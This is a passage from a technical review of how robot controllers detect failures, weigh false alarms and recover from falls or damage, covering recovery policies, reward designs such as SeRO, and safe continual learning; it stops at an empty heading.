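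Li and colleagues tested such a clock with the same procedure as Römer and colleagues' detector. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 97 per cent and the detector scored 71 per cent. The clock matched or beat the detector on four of the five tasks. In a separate experiment with 816 new episodes, the clock scored 50 per cent when every episode ran for a fixed time and 96.5 per cent when successful episodes stopped early.

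The clock never did significantly better than the detector on a measure that rewards early alarms. But among runs still going a quarter of the way through, the detector's balanced accuracy was only 53 to 67 per cent on the four tasks where Li and colleagues could measure it. The progress probe's score depends partly on elapsed time, because it is the estimated work remaining minus the work that should remain by then. If the estimate never changed, the score would still rise with time.

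Even a correct warning may come too late for the robot to recover. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of a simulated robot arm throughout each run, then restored those states and tried different responses from each. Of 66 failed runs by one vision-language-action model (VLA), 34 contained a moment from which either continuing or a scripted recovery move would probably have worked. The last such moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A detector that tracks how long the gripper has been nearly still raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

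### When most alarms are false

Suppose that one check in 1,000 coincides with a real departure from familiar states. A detector catches 95 per cent of departures and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 departures, which produce 95 alarms. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

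A robot that checks 50 times a second would raise one of these false alarms about every two seconds. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

Requiring three alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors on successive checks were independent, because a carpet that looks strange on one check will look strange on the next. With independent errors, false alarms would drop to one in a million, and the detector would still catch 86 per cent of departures that last for all three checks. Combining several checks still helps. When Römer and colleagues used only the latest score, their detectors flagged most successful runs, and adding up recent scores greatly reduced the false alarms.

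Engineers often set the threshold using *conformal prediction*. In the simplest version, an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these scores. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, it is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20.

The argument depends on conditions staying the same. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the guarantee may not hold when they change, which is when a robot most needs its detector. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues aimed for 5 per cent false alarms with a detector modelled on SAFE and got 26.5 per cent on held-out tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains the SAFE detector on deliberately altered scenes, which makes it more reliable under such shifts,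 but an engineer has to think of the alterations in advance.

### The price of a false alarm

How many false alarms a robot can afford depends on what each one triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for an alarm that stops the robot and resets the task. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of the time in a typical successful run at 0.1. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so an immediate alarm saves only the wasted time, worth about 0.23. A false alarm costs about 1.24, because the robot has to reset and start again on a task it would have finished. With failures in 13.7 per cent of runs, the break-even false-alarm rate for a perfect, instant detector is

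$$\frac{0.137}{0.863} \times \frac{0.23}{1.24} \approx 2.9\%.$$

The stalled-gripper detector caught 88 per cent of failures, but so late that it would have helped only if its false-alarm rate were no more than about 1 per cent. The actual rate was 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have done better to ignore it.

In these simulations, the robots failed only by running out of time. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to ten resets, and that stopping instantly would prevent this damage. By the same calculation, a detector would then be worth using even if it raised false alarms on up to about 57 per cent of successful runs. A detector that is not worth using for sorting blocks could therefore be worth using near people, provided that stopping is itself safe.

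A recovery move can be less disruptive than a reset because the robot may carry on with its task afterwards. Responding to the same alarms with a scripted recovery move instead of a reset reduced the added penalty by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, none of the detectors clearly beat doing nothing on the two main sets of tests. The script pauses the arm, lowers it and opens the gripper if it was closing, then pulls back, so a false alarm can make the robot drop something it was holding correctly. With a deliberately weakened policy, the move did more harm than good. Of 87 failed runs, 51 contained a moment from which the robot could recover by continuing, but only 41 contained one from which it could recover by using the script.

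A false alarm may do more harm on a legged robot. An alarm on Munn and colleagues' humanoid can trigger a safe stop, a recovery move or a controlled fall. If a false alarm triggers the fall, a robot that was working normally ends up on the floor, perhaps in a state its policy did not encounter in training.

Chen and Nan's system matches its response to the estimated risk. At moderate risk it adjusts the policy's action slightly, so a false alarm causes only a small detour. A recovery policy takes over only at high risk. In a simulated maze, the share of runs with a collision fell from 59 to 29 per cent, and the robot still completed 94 per cent of its runs.

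### Doing without a detector

A robot would not need to tell whether it had left familiar states if every action it took also led back towards safe ones, as every move in Dijkstra's ring does. Walking is partly like that, since each step of a good gait also corrects a small tilt. But a robot that delivers parcels has to move away from its charging station to do so, so its actions cannot all bring it closer to the station.

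If convergence is required only outside the safe set, the robot can work inside it, but it again needs a detector to tell when it has left. Treating every doubtful state as outside can keep the robot from working. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm experiments with altered timing and delayed images, the filter from Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it used its safety policy so often that the arm frequently stalled.

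A robot could also return on a schedule. If it spends five seconds of every minute going back to a known standing pose, it loses about 8 per cent of its working time, but no departure lasts more than 55 seconds before a return begins. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a similar rule, which stops any run still going at step 168. It required 0.004 more resets per completed task than never stopping, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The stalled-gripper detector required 0.084 more. They could rely on a reset that always works, but a robot on its own needs a return routine that works from wherever it is and does no harm when it runs unnecessarily, for example while the robot is carrying a tray down a staircase.

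## Recovery policies trained before deployment

A return routine can be a trained policy. In the usual design, a *task policy* controls the robot until the estimated risk crosses a threshold. Then a *recovery policy*, rewarded in training only for returning the robot to safety, takes control until the danger has passed and the task policy resumes. Engineers train both policies in advance, so the robot doesn't need to learn anything after an accident.

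Sreenivas and Rao observed that most work on safety concerns robots that are still learning their task. The main experiments with this design also used such robots, but they are relevant to deployed robots because an engineer can leave the recovery policy in place after freezing the task policy.

### Turning back before a crash

The version that later work measures itself against comes from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*. A network called the *safety critic* estimates the risk of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

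$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state breaks a safety constraint, for example because the robot is touching a wall, and 0 otherwise. At every step the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries it out if the action's risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

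The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ determines how far in advance the rule responds to a possible crash. Suppose it is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. A crash that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk of $0.9^k$, so the recovery policy takes over when the crash is 11 steps away or closer. If the crash has only an even chance of happening, the recovery policy takes over when the crash is four steps away or closer.

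A critic can learn about crashes only from examples, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused some deliberately, mostly by steering the robot at the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, the method did much worse without such data, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for it to perform well.

The Recovery RL paper compared methods by the ratio of successes to constraint violations. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical research robot, which had to guide its tip past obstacles using a camera, the ratio was three times that of the next best method. Each method was run three times on the robot.

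In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The robot crashed either because the alarm came too late or because the recovery policy chose bad actions. Every violation ended the attempt, so the policy learned to turn back before a crash but never practiced recovering from one, and it would be of little use to a robot that had already fallen over.

### When to hand control back

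Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, replaced the learned critic with limits that an engineer can read. They simulated a Unitree Laikago, a 24-kilogram quadruped. The recovery policy takes over if the body leaves the height range of 40 to 55 centimetres, tilts more than 15 degrees, moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second, or rolls faster than about 29 degrees per second. These states make up the *trigger set*. A fall is defined as a height below 10 centimetres, so the recovery policy has some room to act.

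Handing control back is harder. If the recovery policy returns control as soon as the robot leaves the trigger set, the task policy may push the robot straight back in. Before the handover, Yang and colleagues therefore use a simplified physical model to predict what the robot would do under the task policy for the next $w$ steps. The recovery policy returns control only if the robot stays outside the trigger set throughout the prediction. The table shows the effect of this check on a simulated robot learning to walk with its feet close together.

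| Rule for handing back | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 steps | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 steps | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Checking 20 steps ahead, about a third of a second, cut falls by 63 per cent. Yang and colleagues had introduced the check partly to reduce use of the recovery policy, but use rose by 83 per cent, presumably because that policy stayed in control for longer each time. Enlarging the trigger set had worse side effects. The largest set they tried reduced falls from 335 to 275 but more than doubled use of the recovery policy and cut the reward by more than half.

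Over four simulated tasks, Yang and colleagues' method had 48.6 per cent fewer falls on average than the methods they compared it with. On a real robot, the smaller Unitree A1, they used a conventional controller tuned in simulation instead of the learned recovery policy, because it worked better there. The A1 did not fall in 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or in 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. These results support the two-policy design, but they don't show a learned recovery policy working on hardware. In the balancing task, moreover, the recovery controller was active for 82.5 per cent of the steps at first and still for 67.5 per cent at the end.

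Rapid switching can be dangerous even if both policies are good. Suppose two numbers describe a robot, its lean $x$ and its speed $y$. At each step, policy A changes $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$ and policy B changes it to $(0, 2x)$. Either policy alone brings the robot to a standstill, upright, within two steps. But if the two alternate, starting with B, the state goes

$$(1,0) \to (0,2) \to (4,0) \to (0,8) \to (16,0)$$

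and keeps growing. The cause is the same as in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' overloaded server, where two parts that each recovered alone kept disturbing each other. Here the remedy is to make each policy keep control for at least two steps. On the real A1, where the look-ahead took too much computation, Yang and colleagues did something similar and let the recovery controller run for one second at a time.

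Their simulations contain a milder case of this problem. In a pacing gait, the legs on the same side move together. The recovery policy uses a different gait, so each handover forced a sudden change and made the robot wobble. About 9.5 per cent of training attempts at pacing ended in a fall, compared with 2.5 per cent for walking with the feet close together.

Keeping the recovery policy in control for longer also has a drawback, because the robot does no useful work in the meantime. Osinenko and colleagues' method is the most extreme case, since its stabilizer eventually keeps control permanently.

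### Random starting states

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a recovery policy for each of three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner from Shen and colleagues' experiments; the four-legged Ant; and the Unitree Go1. They then froze each recovery policy and used it to protect the robot while they trained a task policy.

Each recovery attempt started in a random state to prepare the policy for whatever a clumsy learner might do. The Go1's joints could begin anywhere in their range, with the body 22 to 45 centimetres high, tilted by up to 18 degrees, and almost still. During task training, the recovery policy took over when height and tilt together strayed too far from normal standing. The limit loosened over time, and by the end a tilt of about 11 degrees was enough to exceed it. A tilt of more than 60 degrees or a height outside 22 to 65 centimetres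 counted as a fall.

| Robot | Falls without a recovery policy | Falls with one | Falls while training the recovery policy | Handovers survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 99.8% |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 91.3% |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 97.0% |

Falls during task training dropped by factors of about 255, 43 and 21. Including falls that occurred while the recovery policies were being trained, the factors are 21, 2.0 and 2.8. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that a recovery policy can be trained in simulation or on a protected rig, and that many training runs can share one.

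The last column matters most for a deployed robot. A Go1 that needed its recovery policy once an hour and failed to recover in 3 per cent of those cases would fall about once every 33 hours.

Unlike the Go1's recovery policy, Ant's was unreliable. It took about eight seconds per recovery on average, compared with a fifth of a second for the Go1's. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which penalized strong motor commands, so the policy learned to push too weakly when a robot needed a strong push to recover. They have not retrained it to test this explanation. They deliberately kept the weak policy, arguing that recovery controllers on real robots will also be imperfect.

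They also warn that random starts test a recovery policy on states the designer chose, which can differ from the states where the task policy hands over control. To measure the difference, they logged every state in which a task policy left its permitted region and replayed the recovery from each one. The last column of the table comes from these replays, which cover one training run per robot.

On Ant, the survival rate depended on the task policy as well as the recovery policy. The same frozen recovery policy survived 91.3 per cent of handovers with one task policy, but only 70.4 per cent with another that was trained slightly differently. An engineer who updates a robot's walking policy should therefore measure its recovery again, even if the recovery policy hasn't changed.

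The two task policies differed in how they learned from the recovery policy's interventions. A training program shouldn't credit the task policy with actions that the recovery policy chose. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that it can leave those steps out of one part of the calculation and still have the correct gradient for the pair's joint performance:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t\,:\,s_t \in \mathcal{R}} \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right].$$

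$\mathcal{R}$ is the region where the task policy controls the robot, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward for the whole attempt, including the steps under the recovery policy. The sum has no terms for states outside $\mathcal{R}$, so the task policy's behaviour in those states is a by-product of training on other states, as in the formula from Sutton and colleagues.

The better of the two task policies also learned to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only those from successful recoveries. On Ant, this raised the final reward from 174 to 2,698. The imitation training probably also steered the robot towards states that the weak recovery policy could handle, which would explain the difference in survival.

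Imitation did not enable every robot to do without its recovery policy. With that policy switched off, the trained Go1 fell an average of 0.39 times per ten-second attempt, so Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery policy as a permanent fallback.

A bad recovery policy can be worse than none. In an experiment on a fourth simulated robot, a two-legged walker, researchers first collected 200 states from which the walker nearly always fell if left alone, and counted in how many of them each recovery policy could prevent a fall. They then trained the walker with each policy.

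| Recovery policy | Falls during task training |
|---|---|
| Saves 97% of the test states | 9,634 |
| None | 37,954 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 |

The recovery policy saved 72 per cent of otherwise doomed states but still did harm, probably through its effect on learning. The walker's reward stayed near zero, so the walker kept getting into trouble and fell about once every 67 steps. The test of saved states predicted this outcome, but a recovery policy's score in its own training did not.

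A frozen task policy can't be spoiled in this way, but handing control to the recovery policy needlessly can still cause a fall. Suppose a walking policy would correct 99 out of 100 tilts of 11 degrees by itself. Handing all 100 to a recovery policy that corrects 97 would triple the falls, from one to three. A recovery policy helps only in states where it does better than the task policy would.

The walker experiments also showed that a poor trigger can keep a good recovery policy from running. Daneshmand and colleagues at first combined height in metres and tilt in radians into a single distance from upright. A walker sinking straight down hit the ground at a distance of about 0.55, but by then the threshold had loosened beyond that value. In 61 per cent of the falls, the recovery policy never ran. The team then rescaled height and tilt so that each reached 1 at the moment of a fall, and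 used a tight threshold. These changes produced the 9,634 in the table.

### Once the fall has begun

A robot on a staircase may have to recover when it is already falling. *A stair-climbing robot that catches itself when it falls*, a May 2026 press release from Asia Research News, describes work by Mohan Rajesh Elara's laboratory at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It cites a field study in which stair-climbing robots failed at least 35 times more often on stairs than on level ground. Careful planning can avoid many of these failures, but it can't stop a person from walking into the robot from above.

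Elara's team identified five ways for a tracked robot to fall on stairs: one straight backwards, two sideways and two pivoting. They concluded that an arm mounted at the rear needs at least three joints to brace against all five. In simulation, they trained a policy to move the arm when a force knocked the robot backwards or sideways. Training rewarded stable, upright finishes and penalized flips, falls off the stairs and unnecessary arm movements.

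Success meant stopping the fall and returning the robot to a stable position. Five trained controllers succeeded in 69.4 per cent of attempts on average and took 4.25 seconds, against a target of ten seconds. A hand-written controller succeeded in 38.6 per cent and often made the situation worse by flailing the arm. Because success depended only on the robot's stability, an attempt could count as successful even if the arm struck a person on the stairs.

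The researchers acknowledge that catching 69.4 per cent of falls is not enough for a safety function that works alone under standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. They plan to improve the controller, add mechanical brakes and more fall prevention, and make the policy's decisions easier to explain. Testing will start on a physical rig and then move to a full robot on real stairs. Elara told Tech Briefs that the next phase also includes AI models that predict falls, so the arm would be one of several layers of protection.

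The review *AI-driven quadruped robots* says that older methods for getting a robot up after a fall were brittle because they relied on scripted movements or assumed in advance which parts of the body would touch the ground. Learned policies can push off with whichever parts are touching it. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal Wheeled Robots via Force* (2026) reports reliable recovery on a physical robot with two wheeled legs and no arms. The robot could move as well afterwards as before. The same training method worked for a humanoid with many more joints.

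### A larger training distribution

All of these policies were trained to recover, so a sceptic can accept every result and still object that none of them shows a robot returning from outside its training distribution. Random starts widened that distribution to include some states that were previously unfamiliar. A recovery policy is also a frozen network, and its behaviour outside the wider distribution is as untested as the walking policy's was outside the original one.

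Daneshmand and colleagues' Go1 robot illustrates the objection. Its recovery policy was trained from starting tilts of up to 18 degrees, and the task policy handed over control at tilts of about 11 degrees or less. So nearly all the handovers behind the 97 per cent figure probably happened at heights and tilts within the recovery policy's training range. If this robot were on its back, it would be outside the training distribution of both policies.

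One reply is that a robot doesn't need to recover from every conceivable state. Under Arora and Gouda's definition of fault tolerance, a system only has to return from the states its faults can produce. For a fallen robot on flat ground, those states are bounded because joints have limits and a body can tilt by at most 180 degrees. A designer can drop a simulated robot in every orientation, as *Learning to Recover* did. If training covers every state a fall can produce, the objection mostly doesn't apply to falls.

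A recovery policy can't practise from every possible state. Twelve joints with only three positions each already make 531,441 poses, before counting the body's orientation or speed. When a policy recovers from a random pose, it has almost certainly never met that exact pose before. It must therefore be generalizing at least between its practice states, so the sceptic's strongest case concerns states far from any it practised.

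*ARS* (2024) describes a quadruped controller that learned to get up only on flat ground and was then tested on simulated stairs. It succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts on steps 2.5 centimetres high, 80 per cent at 5 centimetres, 74 per cent at 7.5 and 58 per cent at 10. The controller did generalize beyond its training, but its success rate fell steadily as the steps got higher and less like flat ground. The steps in most buildings are higher than 10 centimetres.

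Elara's team tested their arm controllers on robots 10 per cent larger or smaller than the one used in training, and on stairs with different dimensions. "The controller is not memorising one geometry", Elara said. On the larger robot, the best controller's success rate rose to 87 per cent, but that is hard to compare with the 69.4 per cent average over five controllers. The larger robot may also have been easier to save, because the smaller one was less stable and the success rate on it dropped. The humanoid result is weaker evidence still on this point, because it shows that a training method can work for another body, not that a finished policy can cope with a body it has never controlled.

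Training from broad random starts therefore does seem to help a policy recover from some states it did not practice. An engineer can measure how much by deliberately leaving some conditions out of training and testing the policy on them, as *ARS* did with stairs. But each test covers only a condition that someone thought of. These recovery policies have no proof like the one for Dijkstra's ring, so a high success rate over many random falls measures recovery only from falls of that kind.

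Changes to a robot's body are harder to anticipate than the poses it may fall into. A recovery policy may be trained from 100,000 starting positions, all with four undamaged legs. A fall that cracks a shin would then put the robot outside its training distribution, whatever pose it lands in.

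## Relearning after the robot has left its training distribution

A recovery policy can be relied on only in situations similar to those it was trained on. Outside them, a robot could still learn to return to safe operation by trial and error, as it learned to walk, but it would be doing so in the real world, possibly next to a person it has just hit.

*SeRO*, by Kim and colleagues, retrains a robot's policy in the unfamiliar state the robot has already entered. Nobody has to specify what went wrong or which movements would help.

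### A reward for reaching familiar states

The method needs a number for how unfamiliar a state is. It runs part of the policy network several times with dropout and records how much each output of that part varies. Dividing each variance by the largest value seen in training gives numbers $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The *uncertainty distance* is an average of these numbers in which the larger ones count for more:

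$$d = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

If one output is 0.9 and another is 0.1, the plain average is 0.5 but $d$ is 0.82. Kim and colleagues chose this weighting so that confident outputs can't cancel out an uncertain one.

While the robot is in an unfamiliar state, its reward for each action is $-\lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is a constant and $d$ is measured in the state the action leads to. The robot therefore gets more reward by moving towards states like those in the original policy's training. Once it reaches such a state, the ordinary task reward applies again.

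The program always computes $d$ from a frozen copy of the original policy. This is probably essential, because a network that kept learning while the robot lay on the floor would become confident in that position, and the robot could then get the reward by staying down.

Retraining could also ruin the robot's walking, so SeRO adds a penalty for departing from the original policy $\pi_{\text{org}}$:

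$$L = (1-d)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{org}}\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the retrained policy $\pi$ chooses actions with the same probabilities as the original, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. When the robot is on the floor, $d$ might be 0.9, so the penalty has 10 per cent of its full weight and the robot is fairly free to try new movements. The penalty rises to 95 per cent of its full weight once the robot is back on its feet and $d$ is 0.05.

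The uncertainty distance is used like the count of steps left in the corridor, but there is no proof that some action always lowers it. To get up, a robot may have to pass through a pose even less familiar than lying on its back. It can still learn to do so, because reinforcement learning can accept a temporary loss for a larger gain later, but nothing guarantees that it will.

### Four robots on the floor

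Kim and colleagues trained four simulated robots for a million steps each with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method. They ended a training attempt whenever the robot fell or flipped over. After training, they started the robots in poses that this rule had excluded. The table gives the average return (total task reward per attempt) before any retraining.

| Robot | Unfamiliar starting pose | Return from familiar starts | Return from the unfamiliar pose |
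|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | Upside down | 11,896 | −635 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Lying face up | 3,411 | 758 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | Lying face down | 4,070 | 576 |
| Ant (four legs) | Upside down | 5,555 | 0.9 |

Retraining with the task reward alone failed on all four. The upside-down Ant, for example, learned to move forward on its back because this earned some reward immediately, whereas turning over would have increased its reward only later.

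Giving no reward in unfamiliar states removes that incentive, but then every pose on the floor earns the same reward until the robot happens to get up. HalfCheetah never got up, and the other robots learned more slowly than with SeRO. None of them regained its original performance.

With SeRO, all four robots got up, and their returns recovered to about the original level. HalfCheetah shook its legs to build up rotation, hit the floor and tumbled over. Hopper pushed itself up with the top of its body. In these runs, the experimenters' code labeled the unfamiliar states for the program. SeRO did about as well in a further test where the program identified them by comparing $d$ with a threshold.

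Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recovery via Auxiliary Reward*, base the recovery reward on past success instead of uncertainty. Their method, SRL-AR, sorts state-action pairs by the total reward that followed and trains a network to place pairs with similar totals close together. The recovery reward is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{distance from the low-reward pairs}}{\text{distance from the high-reward pairs}}.$$

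The robot therefore heads for states where it used to do well, which are better targets than states that are merely familiar. Xie and colleagues repeated the four tests and also tried the two parts of their method separately. The table gives the returns after retraining.

| Robot | SAC | SeRO | SRL-AR | SRL-AR's recovery reward only | SRL-AR's penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 372 | 11,468 | 11,378 | 9,375 | 2,113 |
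| Hopper | 115 | 3,355 | 3,532 | 2,933 | 2,469 |
| Walker2D | 137 | 3,648 | 3,833 | 3,814 | 1,733 |
| Ant | 151 | 5,479 | 5,862 | 4,368 | 2,479 |

The recovery reward accounts for most of the improvement. Xie and colleagues report that SRL-AR learns faster than SeRO, but the differences in final return are smaller than the reported standard deviations.

All these figures measure how well the robots did their task, not how safely they did it. Neither recovery reward has a term for harm, so HalfCheetah's flailing tumble would earn full reward even if the first kick hit a bystander. Kim and colleagues also tested only states from which the robot was physically able to recover, so their results don't cover unrecoverable states.

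### Practising on hardware

A simulator can reset a robot, undamaged, to its starting pose after every failed attempt, but a real robot has to continue from wherever the last attempt left it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that learning stops if the robot drops the object it needs, leaves its workspace or gets into a state from which the task can't continue.

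SeRO and SRL-AR have been tried only in simulation. The closest hardware test is in *FAR* (2026), whose tests include three tasks on a real robot arm, an xArm. FAR starts from policies learned from human demonstrations, which rarely include the situations that follow a mistake. An arm that just tries again often repeats the mistake, so FAR adjusts the policy after each failure and adds some exploration to the next attempt. However, an arm bolted to a bench can't fall over, and it can usually try again after a failed grasp.

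Legged robots have also learned on hardware, mostly to improve skills they already had. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2021), an A1 quadruped fine-tuned several skills by itself on a lawn and various indoor floors.

Changing less of the policy seems to make such learning safer. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, freeze the original weights $W_0$ and train only a small addition to each layer:

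$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are very thin. A layer joining 512 neurons to 256 has 131,072 weights, but the thinnest possible $A$ and $B$ have only 768 between them. $B$ starts at zero, so the robot at first behaves exactly as it did before. A pretrained recovery policy takes over if the robot tilts too far.

The researchers deliberately started from a fragile policy and counted failures, such as falls and collisions, during fine-tuning. For trotting, retraining every weight led to an average of 14.25 failures without the recovery policy and 7.5 with it, while SLowRL had none. For jumping, the figures were 69, 17.5 and 2, respectively, though the paper's text gives 27 instead of 17.5. SLowRL used the same recovery policy, so its smaller update probably accounts for the remaining improvement. The researchers also tested the method on a real Unitree Go2.

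SLowRL corrects a policy that already trots or jumps. It argues that the skill learned in simulation is largely right and needs only a small adjustment to suit the real robot. A walking policy, however, has no skill for rolling over, so a small adjustment may not be enough to teach it one.

Another option is to make failure less damaging. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm with force sensors holds up a humanoid while it practises, and the humanoid learned a swinging motion from scratch in 15 minutes. *F4R* (2026) rebuilds the scene of a failure in simulation, varies the conditions that seem to have mattered, and retrains the policy there. The robot avoids dangerous experiments, but the method needs a good enough reconstruction of a failure that may have involved a broken sensor, and the robot has to wait safely until retraining is finished.

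### When the old state no longer helps

A lasting change to the body or the world can leave a robot with no familiar state worth returning to. SeRO might make matters worse. A quadruped standing on a cracked shin may produce normal readings, so $d$ is close to zero. The penalty for leaving the old gait would then be close to its maximum, which would discourage the robot from changing the gait that is breaking its leg.

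Some methods choose a new gait from a prepared collection. Minjoong Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated a six-legged robot that lost a leg, lost the lower part of a leg, or had a leg's joints lock. The program has 24 candidate gaits and predictions of how each would hold up over repeated use. It tries one for 0.75 seconds, and for another 0.75 if the result is promising. It then updates its predictions and walks with the best gait so far before the next trial. After at most ten trials, it settles on a gait. Nobody resets the robot between trials, so a trial that leaves it tilted affects the next one.

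Kim scored the final gait from 0 to 1 on speed, straightness, energy use and stability, relative to an undamaged robot. Over 108 tests, the method scored 0.086 higher than keeping the old gait, and the share of very poor results fell by 17.6 percentage points. But scores were still low after amputations and fractures.

A simpler search, modelled on an earlier method called Intelligent Trial and Error, scored 0.106 below the new method and about 0.02 below making no change at all. A damaged robot that experiments can therefore end up worse off than one that changes nothing. One hazard is that a gait can look good in a brief trial and then deteriorate with continued use.

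*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) presents a program that lets the robot learn new behaviour instead. The program uses a *world model*, a network that predicts future states and rewards. When the prediction error exceeds its usual level by more than three standard deviations, the robot retrains both the model and the policy. Retraining stops when the robot's reward, prediction errors and internal learning signals have settled.

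In simulation, three motors in one leg of an ANYmal quadruped had their speed limits cut to a third. The robot tripped and sometimes fell, but its walk became stable after about four minutes on average over nine runs. In another run, the measurements never settled, and the program eventually stopped.

They also moved a policy from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale car. At first the car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. Its driving became stable after about eight minutes, and it matched its reward in simulation after a little over half an hour. The researchers then put socks on the rear wheels. The car slipped and sometimes spun out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20 per cent until it learned to drive slightly slower.

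This is a real robot adapting to a real change, but Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a robot using reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Several crashes are acceptable for a model car but not for a car on a public road.

A robot may be able to relearn without a reward if only a sensor has failed. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, each of several networks learns the task from a random subset of the sensor readings. When one reading goes wrong, the networks that never used it still choose sensible actions. The robot combines the networks' proposed actions, giving more weight to the confident networks. After every step, each network learns to imitate the combined action.

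Simulated Ants recovered from an offset in one joint reading when each of their networks received 50 or 70 per cent of the readings, but not when every network received all of them, presumably because the fault then affected every network at once. Recovery from a completely dead sensor was only partial, and the researchers have not tested several faults together.

A robot can also relearn quickly after physical damage if the damage is narrow enough. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes soft actuators whose built-in force sensing became inaccurate after cuts and burns. Adaptation reduced the sensing error by 87 per cent on average.

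Engineers can avoid relearning if they can foresee the damage. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in advance to cope with motors losing power, partly by changing how often the robot steps. They tested it on a real 68-kilogram quadruped on flat ground. This avoids experiments on a damaged robot, but someone must again have thought of the fault beforehand.

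### Forgetting how to be safe

Domberg and Schildbach discard experience from before a change because old data might keep the car cornering too fast with the socks on. The car may then have to relearn how to drive without them when they come off. Losing an earlier skill during later training is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and a robot can forget its safety rules in the same way.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this on a simulated HalfCheetah that repeatedly lost a leg and got it back. The speed limit, 3.2 metres per second, never changed. Some of the methods used *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which adds the penalty

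$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is a weight's value after earlier training, $\theta_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old behaviour depended on that weight. Weights with a large $F_i$ therefore become hard to change.

| Training method | Final reward | Earlier gains forgotten | Cost of speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 2,079 | 24% | 7,368 |
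| With a safety constraint (CPO) | 1,536 | 59% | 496 |
| Ordinary with EWC | 2,037 | 24% | 6,423 |
| EWC and a penalty for speeding | 1,631 | 18% | 393 |

The constrained method mostly obeyed the limit but forgot the most. EWC alone preserved whatever behaviour had earned reward, including speeding. Combining EWC with a speeding penalty worked best here. But in a harder setting, where a robot arm had to work around a coffee mug without tipping it, the combination completed only 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 85 per cent for the constrained method.

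In the arm experiments, the constrained method's safety violations jumped when the task changed, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the arm was given the same task a second time. For a damaged robot, the equivalent moment is just after the accident, when people may be coming to help. Coursey and colleagues also told their programs when each change happened, which a deployed robot would have to detect itself.

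### Going back to earlier weights

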